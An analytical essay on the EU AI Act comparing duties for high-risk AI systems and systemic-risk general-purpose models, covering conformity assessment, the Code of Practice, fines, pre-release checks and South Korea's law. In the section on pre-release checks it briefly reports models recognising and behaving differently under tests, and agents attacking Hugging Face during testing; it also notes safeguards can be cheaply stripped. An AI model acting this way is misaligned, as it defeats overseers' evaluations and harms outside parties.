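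A company can hold both roles even if it sells nothing. According to the European Commission, a developer's internal use of a general-purpose model counts as placing it on the market if that use affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer that screened its own job applicants with an unreleased model would be the provider of both the model and the hiring system, and also the hiring system's deployer.

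When one company develops a general-purpose model and also provides a system built on it, the main effect is simpler supervision. The Act gives the AI Office powers over such systems, and the Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment sought to centralise this oversight further. The company may then answer to one office for both sets of duties, but it still has to meet both.

### Assistants whose terms forbid high-risk uses

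The Act's recitals say that a general-purpose system may be high-risk by itself. Carey finds this puzzling, because such a system has no particular use to match against Annex III. The Commission's draft guidelines address this by saying that a provider that presents its assistant as suitable for almost anything intends the listed uses too. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed assistants are high-risk, and thinks it may be hard to rebut. Many providers advertise their assistants for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions, so chatbots with no listed use may be less common than they seem.

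Suppose a provider does everything the draft asks. Its terms, instructions and advertising all clearly and consistently rule out hiring, but a recruiter still pastes fifty CVs into the assistant and asks for a ranking.

Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) notes that foreseeable misuse doesn't in itself become part of a system's purpose. The assistant would therefore not become high-risk for the provider, even though the recruiter's use was predictable. If the provider hadn't excluded that use, its predictability would have counted against the provider, because the draft guidelines include feasible and foreseeable high-risk uses in a system's purpose unless the provider excludes them.

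The recruiter's employer may be worse off. If it has changed the assistant's intended purpose, Article 25(1) makes it the provider of a high-risk system. It would struggle to meet a provider's duties because it didn't build the assistant and can't demand help under Article 25(2) from a provider that had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. It is unsettled whether a single ranking changes the assistant's purpose or whether the employer must adopt it as its regular hiring tool.

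The draft also doesn't specify how hard a provider must try to enforce its own ban. A provider might learn from its records that thousands of recruiters ignore the terms. If it then adds a button that sorts CVs, the product promotes use in hiring and the ban no longer protects the provider. If it does nothing, the draft leaves unclear whether the ban still protects it. The status of the underlying model is the same in every version of the example.

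### Agents

This overlap is routine for AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate category. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it usually has some form of interface, which also makes it a system. The rules for both models and systems therefore apply, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

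A model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission considers whether to designate the model as having systemic risk, and providers of systemic-risk models must account for use by agents when they manage risk. But autonomy alone doesn't make a system high-risk. An agent that reads job applications and selects people for interview is generally high-risk, while one that books holidays without asking anyone is not, because Annex III doesn't list booking holidays.

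### Whether the overlap rules out a ranking

These cases don't rule out ranking the two categories, because ranking one above the other doesn't require a product in both to rank above itself. High risk, for example, ranks above limited risk even though a chatbot inside a high-risk system falls under both.

A legislator could also deal with the overlap by letting the stricter category prevail. This would be harmless if the stricter category's duties included all those of the other. Let H be the duties that come with a high-risk system and S those that come with a systemic-risk model. If S were a subset of H, a product in both categories would owe H and nothing would be lost. But each set includes duties that the other lacks. If H prevailed for the hiring tool, nobody would have to test whether the model could help an attacker. If S prevailed, nobody would have to make sure that a recruiter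 could overrule the tool. The Act instead applies both:

D = H ∪ S

D is the set of all duties connected with the product, and the symbol ∪ means that D includes everything in either set. These duties often fall on different companies, and neither company can meet the other's duties by meeting its own. For example, the hiring firm has to make its tool fairer, while the developer has to secure its model against theft.

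A measure aimed at the system may also fail to fix a problem in the model. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had trained the underlying model on personal data. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the data may already have become embedded in the model, which the disclosures didn't change.

Because both sets of duties apply to the hiring tool, neither category can replace the other. A person can accept this and still believe that one set addresses the graver danger, but that ranking wouldn't tell either company which rules to follow.

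*Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* is consistent with this. Christakis and Karathanasis accept that the categories are "not mutually exclusive" and expect several systems built on general-purpose models to become high-risk because of how they are used. But they also write of a "systemic risk" system, which applies the model's label to the product. The hiring tool would then appear in two layers of their pyramid. This is manageable if the layers represent sources of risk, but confusing if a company expects to find its product in only one layer.

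### Why systemic risk doesn't fit inside high risk

Christakis and Karathanasis also mention that systemic risk might belong inside high risk in other schemes, but they don't develop the idea. Under the AI Act, it would mean that everything with systemic risk is also high-risk. The general chatbot is a counterexample, because its model has systemic risk but the chatbot has no listed use and isn't high-risk. High risk doesn't fit inside systemic risk either, since the hiring tool on a small specialised model is high-risk and contains no systemic-risk model.

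Supporters of "inside" could reply that the chatbot is a rare exception, because the draft guidelines would make most general assistants high-risk. Even if that proves true, an assistant's category would depend on how its provider describes it, and any provider could create another exception by consistently excluding the listed uses. A spam filter or a holiday-booking agent built on the same model would also be an exception. A model can also have systemic risk before it is part of any system. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will pass the compute threshold. At that point, there may be no product and no intended purpose to compare with Annex III.

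Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova write that general-purpose models may be high-risk by themselves, which would allow one label to contain the other. The recital on this point, however, refers to general-purpose systems, not models, so their loose wording makes the idea look more plausible than it is. A legislator could still decide to treat every systemic-risk model as high-risk, but that would require a new rule.

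### Carey's gap between models and systems

The chatbot also illustrates a gap that Carey sees in the Act. A model can cause harm only once someone puts it into a system, yet the Act places the duties about systemic risk on the model's provider. If a system's use isn't listed in Annex III, its provider has at most some transparency duties, however dangerous the model inside may be. Carey fears that companies could exploit this by putting powerful models into products that officially pose minimal risk.

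A small firm might build a coding assistant on a leading model. Annex III doesn't list software development as a high-risk use, so the high-risk rules wouldn't require the firm to check whether an attacker could use the assistant to break into hospital networks. Such an attack would cause the kind of harm that the systemic-risk category is meant to address.

Carey goes further and argues that any system with a systemic-risk model inside necessarily carries the model's systemic risk, which is too broad. A spam filter that can only label a message "spam" or "not spam" can't give anyone instructions for making a pathogen. It might contribute to a different systemic harm, for example if thousands of email services relied on the same model and it failed. How much of a model's risk passes into a system depends on what the system allows its users and the model to do. A narrower version of Carey's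 objection still holds, because the firm's design choices affect the systemic risk and the Act doesn't require the firm to consider it.

The best reply is that the model's provider already has to consider it. According to the European Commission's summary, Article 55 requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release and use. The definition of systemic risk also covers harm that spreads along the supply chain. The developer of the model in the coding assistant must therefore consider attacks that people might carry out through such products. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests makes every product that uses it safer. The gap is then largely a division of labour, in which the company that knows the model best assesses the risks.

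This reply is strongest when products access the model through the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor requests and cut off a customer. It is weaker when companies run the model on their own computers, because the developer may not know which products exist or how people use them. The Act requires developers to give information to the companies that build on their models, but it does not require makers of unlisted systems to send information back, since the written agreements under Article 25(4) apply only to high-risk systems.

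A company can strip out a model's safeguards with far less than a third of the original training computation, so it wouldn't become the model's new provider under the Commission's rough guide. But the guide is only an indication. The underlying test includes whether a modification significantly changes the systemic risk, and the Commission could decide that removing the safeguards does. The company would then have to take on the duties for the modified model.

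The Act's bans apply to every AI system, including unlisted ones, and the Commission notes that the ban on harmful manipulation may require safeguards in an agent's design. But that ban does little to stop a coding assistant from helping an attacker.

Carey's gap does not by itself justify ranking systemic risk higher. It shows where the high-risk rules miss a danger and a duty may be missing, but not how likely or severe the resulting harm is, and some of the dangers missed may be minor.

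Carey himself is cautious about closing the gap, and warns that heavier duties for companies further down the chain could overburden small firms and spread risk management across too many of them. A five-person firm that sells a coding assistant can't realistically test whether a leading model would help someone build a weapon, and 5,000 such firms would mostly repeat each other's tests. A small firm could more easily keep the developer's safeguards in place and report serious misuse to the developer. The developer would still do the main assessment, but with information about products it can't otherwise see.

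## What each category requires, and what a change of order would alter

In *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act*, Christakis and Karathanasis argue that the Act is stricter with providers of high-risk systems than with model providers, because high-risk systems need a conformity assessment before sale and models do not. They take this as support for ranking systemic risk below high-risk systems. The EU has since changed the high-risk rules.

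### The duties side by side

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended many of the AI Act's high-risk rules but did not change Articles 52, 53, 55 or 101, which contain the main duties and fines for systemic-risk models. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the amendments in the text of the Act.

| Subject | High-risk AI system | Systemic-risk model |
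|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Continuous process covering health, safety and fundamental rights (Art. 9) | Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks at EU level (Art. 55) |
| Data | Relevant, representative data with as few errors as possible (Art. 10) | Copyright policy and public summary of training content (Art. 53) |
| Documentation | Technical file, automatic logs, instructions for deployers (Arts. 11–13) | Technical file for the AI Office, information for companies building on the model (Art. 53) |
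| Human oversight | People must be able to overrule or stop the system (Art. 14) | No equivalent |
| Security | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity suited to the purpose (Art. 15) | Protection of the model and its physical infrastructure (Art. 55) |
| Checks before release | Conformity assessment by the provider or an outside body (Art. 43) | Model evaluation, including simulated attacks; no approval needed (Art. 55) |
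| Registration | EU database for most Annex III uses (Art. 49) | Notice to the Commission, which publishes a list (Art. 52) |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 10 or 2 in graver cases (Art. 73) | "Without undue delay" (Art. 55); 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| Authority | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Art. 99) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Art. 101) |
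| Date of application | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025, with fines since 2 August 2026 |

Some high-risk duties have no counterpart for models because they concern the people the system is used on. Under Article 26, an employer that uses the hiring tool must follow its instructions, assign trained staff to oversee it and tell workers' representatives about it. Public bodies and some banks and insurers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use certain systems. People can obtain an explanation of an individual decision based on an Annex III system, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a database copy of the amended law. A rejected applicant can therefore ask the employer about the tool's part in the decision, but has no such right against the developer of the model inside the tool.

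The rules on incidents are more alike. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report an incident as soon as it establishes a likely causal link to the system, and at most 15 days after it or the deployer learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

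Article 55 sets no reporting deadline in days for model providers, but the Code of Practice does. Its signatories accept the same limits for deaths and disrupted infrastructure, and a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* points out that the Commission's draft guidance covers only the high-risk rule, and advises companies under both regimes to align their reporting.

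### Who assesses a high-risk system

Most providers of Annex III systems will carry out their own conformity assessments. Under Article 43, as SpringLex reproduces it, providers in seven of the eight areas use "internal control", a procedure that doesn't involve a notified body. A notified body is an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* sets out internal control. The provider checks that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for building and monitoring its products, meets the Act's requirements. It examines its own technical documentation to see whether the system complies, and confirms that the way it designed the system and will monitor it matches that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, which products need for sale in much of the EU's regulated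 market.

For biometrics, the remaining area, Article 43 as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu lets a provider that has applied the relevant standards choose between internal control and a notified body. If the standards don't exist or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. Christakis and Karathanasis describe a stricter rule, writing that biometric systems always need an outside assessor. When police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

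| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III areas other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit and exam scoring | The provider |
| Biometrics, with the relevant standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice |
| Biometrics, without them | A notified body, or a public authority for police and immigration uses |
| Products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the law on that product requires |
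| Cars, aircraft and machinery | Whoever the sector's own law requires; Article 43 doesn't apply |

For products such as medical devices, the assessor checks the AI requirements as part of the assessment that the product law already requires. The 2026 amendment makes clear that adding a high-risk AI component doesn't by itself force a manufacturer to use an outside body. If the law on toys lets a manufacturer assess its own toy after applying the official standards, the manufacturer can still do so, provided it has also applied standards covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

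According to VDE, a German standards and testing organisation, a substantial modification to a system requires a new assessment unless the provider planned and documented the change in advance. A hiring firm that expects to retrain its tool every quarter can therefore describe the retraining in its original documentation and avoid four assessments a year.

The contrast that Christakis and Karathanasis draw holds for medical devices and much of biometrics. For hiring, credit scoring, education and most other listed uses, system providers assess their own systems, much as model providers evaluate their own models. The system provider's assessment follows a fixed procedure and ends in a signed legal declaration, which makes it easier to hold the provider to account, but no authority has to see the file before the product goes on sale.

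### The Code of Practice as a means of compliance

*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds a few duties to those that every provider of a general-purpose model has, but it doesn't specify how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides more detail. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the code's Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its Safety and Security chapter is only for those whose models have systemic risk.

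A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter commits itself to a sequence of steps:

1. It writes a framework explaining how it will assess systemic risks and what level of risk it will accept.
2. It identifies the risks of a particular model, tests the model and estimates how likely and severe each harm is.
3. It adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
4. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release.
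5. It monitors the model afterwards, reports serious incidents and updates the assessment.

The signatory must also have independent outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. This duty goes further than anything the hiring firm must do. The AI Office routinely receives a report about each new model, whereas a national authority may never see the hiring firm's file. But the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, so the signatory can release the model while officials are still reading it.

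The Code also regulates a company's internal organisation. The European Commission's legal analysis *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) says that signatories must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Providers of high-risk systems have a comparable duty under Article 17, which requires an accountability framework for management and staff.

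Signing the Code is voluntary. In the summer of 2025, Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Under Article 55(2), a provider that does not adhere to the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, unless it follows an official European standard.

Those standards would give providers stronger protection. A company that follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. A regulator who disagrees has to overcome that presumption. The European Union states in the 2026 amendment that codes of practice have limited legal effect and give no such presumption. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal act, which could have made the code valid throughout the EU.

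The European Parliament's researchers found that by October 2026 the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, after missing deadlines in April and August 2025. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. Model providers can nevertheless already use their legal route to compliance, though it is weaker than the one for high-risk systems, most of which is not yet usable.

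### Whether heavier duties show a higher rank

The Act is supposed to impose stricter rules where the risk is greater. Christakis and Karathanasis work backwards, inferring greater risk from stricter rules. That can be a sensible way to discover what legislators believed, but using the resulting rank to defend the rules would be circular, because the lighter duties for models would be justified by a rank derived from those same duties.

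The difference in duties is weak evidence even of what the legislators believed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader thinks it equally likely that the legislators considered models less dangerous than high-risk systems or more dangerous. If they considered models less dangerous, the chance that they would leave out a conformity assessment for models was 80%. If they considered models more dangerous, the chance was still 60%, because nobody had a tested method for certifying a model and some governments worried about the effect on European developers. Learning that the Act has no such assessment then raises the probability that they considered models less dangerous from 50% to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%.

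Counting duties doesn't help much, because the number depends on how they are drafted. Article 55 lists four duties for systemic-risk models, and the Code's Safety and Security chapter covers much the same ground in ten commitments without making the duties stricter. One demanding duty, such as protecting a model from skilled thieves, may also take more effort than several record-keeping requirements.

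The amendment is another reason not to rank the categories by their duties under the AI Act. In July 2026 the EU moved machinery out of the group of products to which the high-risk duties apply directly, so an industrial robot would have moved down the pyramid that month without becoming any safer. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the separate law on machinery, to apply by August 2028. Similarly, some other regulated products are as dangerous as before, but the Commission must specify lighter requirements for them by August 2027 because their own laws already protect people equally well.

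The two sets of duties also require different kinds of assessment. An assessor of a high-risk system can compare the finished product with its purpose. For example, a tool for ranking nurses should rank qualified nurses above unqualified ones, and shouldn't mark women down. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to test against, so its assessor has to consider what anyone could use it to do. If an attempt to make the model help with an attack fails, that doesn't prove a cleverer attempt would fail too.

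This explains some of the gaps in the table. A model has no duty of human oversight because, until someone builds it into a system, there may be no decision for a person to oversee. A hiring tool doesn't need to be protected like a leading model's parameters, because an attacker would gain little by stealing it. A duty can therefore be absent because it wouldn't make sense for that kind of product, however dangerous the product is.

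Christakis and Karathanasis are right if they mean only that the Act controls the sale of some high-risk products more strictly than the release of models. A manufacturer of surgical software can't sell it until an outside body approves it, but a company can release a systemic-risk model without that kind of approval. This difference supports ranking part of the high-risk category above systemic-risk models by strictness before release, but it doesn't show which poses the greater risk.

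### Fines and supervisors

The maximum fines could serve as a simple measure of how seriously the legislators took each category. For large companies, they are the same for both categories and lower than for banned practices. A provider with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for breaking the main rules on either high-risk systems or models. Banned practices carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, which would be €1.4 billion for the same company.

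For large companies, the maximum fine in both categories is a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two, and the 2026 amendment extended this to "small mid-caps", firms that have outgrown that group but have fewer than 750 staff. Article 101 has no such concession for model providers. A firm with 500 staff and a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to €3 million for breaching the high-risk duties but up to €15 million for breaching the duties on models.

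A provider of a high-risk AI system that gives a regulator misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, while a model provider that misleads the Commission can face the full 3%. But the amendment lets the AI Office impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies whose AI systems it supervises, and Article 101 contains no equivalent for models. A company with an annual turnover of €7.3 billion, or €20 million a day, could therefore owe up to €1 million for each day it refused an inspection of its hiring tool.

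National authorities supervise most high-risk systems. The amendment makes the AI Office solely responsible for systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. There are exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts and some systems of law-enforcement agencies and banks. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

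For models, the Commission can demand documents, test the model, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. These powers are substantial, but they let the Commission correct a provider after it has acted and don't require the provider to obtain a licence first.

### When the duties apply

Model providers' duties began to apply a year before the Commission gained the power to fine them, and a company whose model was already on the market in August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply. The amendment postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and by a year for regulated products.

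A leading model therefore has binding duties today and a hiring tool has none, so a ranking by current duties would reverse the Grenoble order until December 2027. The order would reverse because standards and national authorities are late, not because the danger has changed, so a ranking that depends on which rules are in force is unstable.

A longer-lasting difference is in how the rules treat older products. Older general-purpose models have a deadline to comply. But according to the European Union, a provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the rules began to apply can keep selling units of the same type and model without an assessment, as long as the design stays the same. A hiring tool that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk duties for many years. If its maker intends it for public authorities, the maker and those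 authorities must comply by August 2030.

Enforcement has barely begun. The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so no authority can have penalised a breach of them. In the best-known action on models, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 for details of their incidents. A request for information is a small burden on a company compared with a fine, and it's too early to tell which set of duties regulators will enforce more strictly.

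### What compliance costs

Strictness could also be measured by cost instead of the number of duties. The Commission estimated in the memorandum accompanying its 2021 proposal that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs equal 5% to 9% of the system's value. Companies that use such a system would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

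In their 2021 supporting study for the Commission, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues broke the requirements into tasks, estimated the hours each would take and multiplied these by a wage. The resulting cost depends heavily on what a company already does. A firm that already keeps good records has little extra to pay, while a firm with no quality management system would need €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to run it. For a small firm with a single product, the fixed cost could exceed the value of the product.

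The figures were soon disputed. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), Mueller, of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, predicted that it would cost €31 billion over five years. Laurer, Renda and Yeung replied in *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that he had misread the study. The study's highest estimate, an extra 17% on the cost of an AI system, applied only to high-risk systems and only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. If a tenth of AI investment goes to high-risk systems, even that rate adds only 1.7% to total investment.

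All these estimates predate the rules on systemic-risk models, so none includes the cost of complying with them. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer employs 30 people to meet these rules at €200,000 each per year, and spends another €4 million a year on outside evaluators and computing for tests. Compliance would cost it €10 million a year, or 2% of a €500 million annual model budget.

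The developer would pay about a thousand times the hiring firm's roughly €10,000, but this would be a smaller share of its spending, so the Act would be stricter with the developer in absolute terms and with the hiring firm in relative terms. A legislator worried about small companies would look at the share, while one who wants to know how much safety work the law brings about would look at the total. Neither number measures risk, since the cost of a safeguard may not reflect how much harm it prevents.

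### If systemic risk ranked above

Some high-risk products already need an outside assessment before sale. If legislators ranked systemic risk above high risk and wanted the duties to match, they would have to require at least an independent check before a company releases a systemic-risk model, with the power to delay the release.

The EU could build on an existing arrangement to check models before sale. The 2026 amendment makes the AI Office responsible for pre-sale checks on those systems under its supervision that need an outside assessor. The Office must have notified bodies carry out the checks, at the provider's expense. A model developer that built its own emotion-recognition product could therefore have to wait for approval from an outside body acting for the Commission, although the model inside the product needs no such approval. Extending the arrangement to models would remove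 this mismatch.

An independent check has clear advantages where harm is hard to undo. If a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy them, and no authority can recall every copy. A developer that has announced a launch date has a reason to read ambiguous test results favourably, which an assessor without a stake in the launch doesn't have. Experts in the survey described earlier also favoured outside audits before release.

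A check before release depends on the accuracy of its test, and dangerous models may be rare, so most of the models it delays could be safe. For example, if 10 of every 1,000 releases would be seriously dangerous, and the test catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, the assessor would hold back 8 dangerous models and about 50 safe ones. Roughly six in seven of the delays would be mistakes. Further tests could clear most of the safe models but would add more delay.

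Whether that price is worth paying depends on the harm avoided. Let q be the chance that a model is dangerous, d the chance that the test catches it, a the chance that a dangerous model causes a disaster if released, and L the loss from that disaster. The check pays for itself when

q × d × a × L > C

where C is the average cost of a check, including delay. With q at 1%, d at 80%, a at 10% and a loss of €10 billion, the left side is €8 million per model. A check that cost €20 million would fail the test, but with a loss of €100 billion the left side would be €80 million and the check would easily pass. Someone who ranks systemic risk higher because of its severity will tend to accept a large L, and the formula then supports the check even if most delays are mistaken.

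Assessing models would be difficult in practice. An assessor can check a lift against an agreed safety standard, but the Commission hasn't yet asked for one for models. Without a standard, assessors would have to use their own judgment to decide whether a model passes, and companies would challenge their decisions in court. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Apollo Research reported in March 2025 that one leading model often did recognise tests.

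Frequent releases would add to the workload. If 25 models each had a new version every month, assessors would have to do 300 checks a year. At 20 weeks of one person's work per check, that is 6,000 weeks, or about 130 full-time specialists. The amendment requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but developers want to hire the same specialists. Under the rule for high-risk systems, changes planned and documented in advance need no new assessment. A similar rule for these models would reduce the workload, but some unexpected changes in what a model can do would go unassessed.

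An assessor needs deep access to the model, which creates another place someone could steal it from. A check before release would also come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, and a rule about release wouldn't have stopped them. To cover such cases, the law would have to require an earlier check, for instance before a developer gives a new model internet access or uses it widely inside the company.

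A European check also has a geographical limit. If a developer releases a model in the United States while a European assessor is still testing it, an attacker abroad can use it against a European hospital. Europeans would then go without the model's benefits for a few months but still bear part of the risk. Delaying release in the EU protects people there best against harms from using the model in Europe, such as many local products failing at once.

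As a smaller step, legislators could make the Code's outside evaluation a legal duty for every provider of a systemic-risk model, and require a wait of perhaps 30 days between the report to the AI Office and the release. The model wouldn't need an assessor's approval, but if the report revealed a serious problem, the AI Office could use its existing powers before a release it couldn't reverse.

### If systemic risk ranked below

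If high-risk systems ranked above systemic risk, it would be easy to defend the current rule that models need no approval before release. The law would treat a model as a component whose risk depends mostly on later use, and would apply its strictest checks to finished products with sensitive purposes. The Commission says in its overview of the duties on general-purpose models that it is reviewing the compute threshold, and officials who favored this order would be more willing to raise it.

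Ranking high-risk systems above systemic risk also has advantages. National authorities could concentrate on systems that already make decisions about people, where they can observe errors and help the victims. Developers could release general-purpose models sooner, and companies that know the setting in which a system is used would do the testing.

The weakness is that the hiring firm usually can't inspect the model. If it reaches the model through the developer's servers, it sees only the inputs and outputs. It can submit 10,000 pairs of CVs, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, and compare the rankings. If the model favours men, the firm can filter the results or switch to another model, but it can't examine the first model's training data or retrain it. It may also have to repeat the tests whenever the developer updates the model.

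Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the firm and its model supplier, and the amended law allows fines for suppliers that fail to make one. This helps a little, because a small firm can point to the duty when negotiating with a much larger developer. But the agreement only has to let the firm comply with its own obligations. Those concern hiring, so they would give the firm no reason to ask whether the model can help someone attack a power grid.

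The cost of testing would also multiply. If 5,000 firms each spent €20,000 testing the same model for the same general faults, they would spend €100 million in total. The developer could test it once for €10 million and share the results. Some repetition is useful because a fault may appear only in hiring, for example, but every firm would also have to pay for the same general tests.

A legislature that ranked systemic risk below high-risk systems would still need developers to test their models and pass on what they learn. If it cut those duties to match the lower rank, providers of high-risk systems would have less information for the assessments the legislature was relying on. Makers of products not listed as high-risk, such as coding assistants, wouldn't have to do the tests that model developers no longer had to do.

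## Laws and proposals that avoid a single order

A legislature can avoid ranking systemic risk against high risk by grading systems on what people use them for and models on what they can do, without comparing the two sets of grades. Similarly, a car has a crash-test rating and an emissions class, and a buyer can use both without deciding whether a poor score is worse on one than on the other.

### Two tracks in the AI Act

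Official descriptions of the AI Act, such as those of the European Parliament's research service and the Bundesnetzagentur, fit this third answer because they separate the risk levels for systems from the rules for models. The Act puts the rules for systems in Chapters II to IV and those for models in Chapter V.

On this reading, the Act has two tracks, and a company's result on one doesn't affect its result on the other. This explains why lawyers can't find an order in the text. It doesn't rule out adding a common scale from outside the text, and the Act's general definition of risk would be a natural starting point.

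### Gasiola's test for a risk level

Gil Gasiola gives a legal reason for keeping the tracks separate, although he writes about the risk pyramid, not the ranking of models. Because a system's risk level determines its provider's duties, the levels work only if every AI system falls into exactly one, which requires a bottom level for systems that fit nowhere else. He finds two places where the pyramid does not meet this condition.

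The first is the "limited risk" layer. Its transparency duties apply alongside the levels, so treating it as a level would put some high-risk systems on two levels at once. The duties also apply separately, so a system that talks to people but generates no synthetic content only has to disclose that it is a machine.

The second is the missing layer for exempted Annex III systems. Their providers must document the assessment and, as the law stood when Gasiola wrote in 2025, register the system, so these systems aren't minimal-risk. He calls their level "non-high risk", which gives his corrected ladder four levels: unacceptable, high, non-high and minimal.

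He then replaces the pyramid with a diagram of yes-or-no questions. One of his examples is a system that decides which applicants a university admits:

1. Does Article 5 ban the practice? No, so the provider can skip the questions about exceptions to the bans.
2. Is the system a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs a third-party assessment? No.
3. Does Annex III list the use? Yes, because it includes decisions on admission to education.
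4. Does the system pose a significant risk? If so, it is high-risk. If not, it is non-high-risk.

Gasiola leaves the fourth answer open, and his diagram omits the rule on profiling. That rule would decide most real cases, because a tool that evaluates applicants from their personal data is profiling them and is therefore always high-risk. A tool that only checks whether each file contains a school certificate might be exempt.

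The questions about exceptions matter for other systems. The Act bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. If a factory uses such a system for safety, for example to notice when a crane operator panics, the system still endangers workers' rights, but its benefit outweighs that danger. Gasiola would class it as high-risk without further questions. By contrast, the ban on predicting crimes covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. A system that predicts crimes in another way falls outside the ban because it is not excessively dangerous, so its provider continues to the second question.

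The legislators didn't specify in the Act what happens to a system that escapes a ban because its benefits outweigh its risks. Gasiola places such a system directly in the high-risk level, arguing that the levels would otherwise be incoherent. The Act's ranking is therefore incomplete even for AI systems alone.

In a footnote, he writes that the rules on general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, also operate in parallel. The diagram has no question about the model, so the university's tool gets the same result whether it runs on one of the world's most capable models or on a small one.

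His reasoning about transparency also applies to systemic risk. Duties that can apply at any risk level are not themselves a level, and a systemic-risk model can be part of a high-risk, exempted or minimal-risk system. By this test, the extra layer in the Grenoble pyramid is a mistake for the same reason as the limited-risk layer.

Christakis and Karathanasis have a good reply to Gasiola. Their pyramid represents criticality, so a layer shows how dangerous something is and doesn't have to determine which rules a company must follow. Gasiola's test shows that the layers can't be used to classify products, but it doesn't show that they can't be used to compare dangers.

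### An order with gaps

Without a single order, many comparisons are still possible. Suppose each product has a system level s, which is minimal, non-high or high, and a model level m, which is not general-purpose, general-purpose or systemic-risk. One product ranks at or above another if it is at least as high on both tracks:

(s₁, m₁) ≥ (s₂, m₂) if s₁ ≥ s₂ and m₁ ≥ m₂

Mathematicians call this a partial order, because it can leave some pairs unranked. Three levels on each track make nine combinations, which form 36 pairs. The rule ranks 27 of them. For instance, a hiring tool on a leading model ranks above a hiring tool on a small specialised model. The other nine pairs are unranked because one product is higher as a system and the other has the higher-level model, as with a hiring tool on a small model and a general chatbot on a leading one.

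People who disagree about "above" and "below" could therefore agree on three-quarters of the comparisons. They would have to accept that a higher level on either track never makes a product safer, which isn't always true. A leading model may interpret an unusual CV more accurately than a small model does, and a hiring tool built on the leading model may assess applicants more fairly.

### South Korea and Brazil

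South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and contains both kinds of duty. Its use-based category is called "high-impact" AI, which readers may confuse with the EU law's "high-impact capabilities", a feature of models. A system is high-impact if it can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights and operates in a listed field, such as energy, medical care, hiring or lending. The company responsible must manage the system's risks, protect its users, keep people in charge of it and, as far as technically possible, explain its results. A company that is unsure whether its system qualifies can ask the science ministry.

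A separate article covers systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and the ministry can set further conditions. The companies responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare for incidents, and report to the ministry. A medical assistant trained with that much computation could fall under both articles, in which case the companies responsible for it would have both sets of duties.

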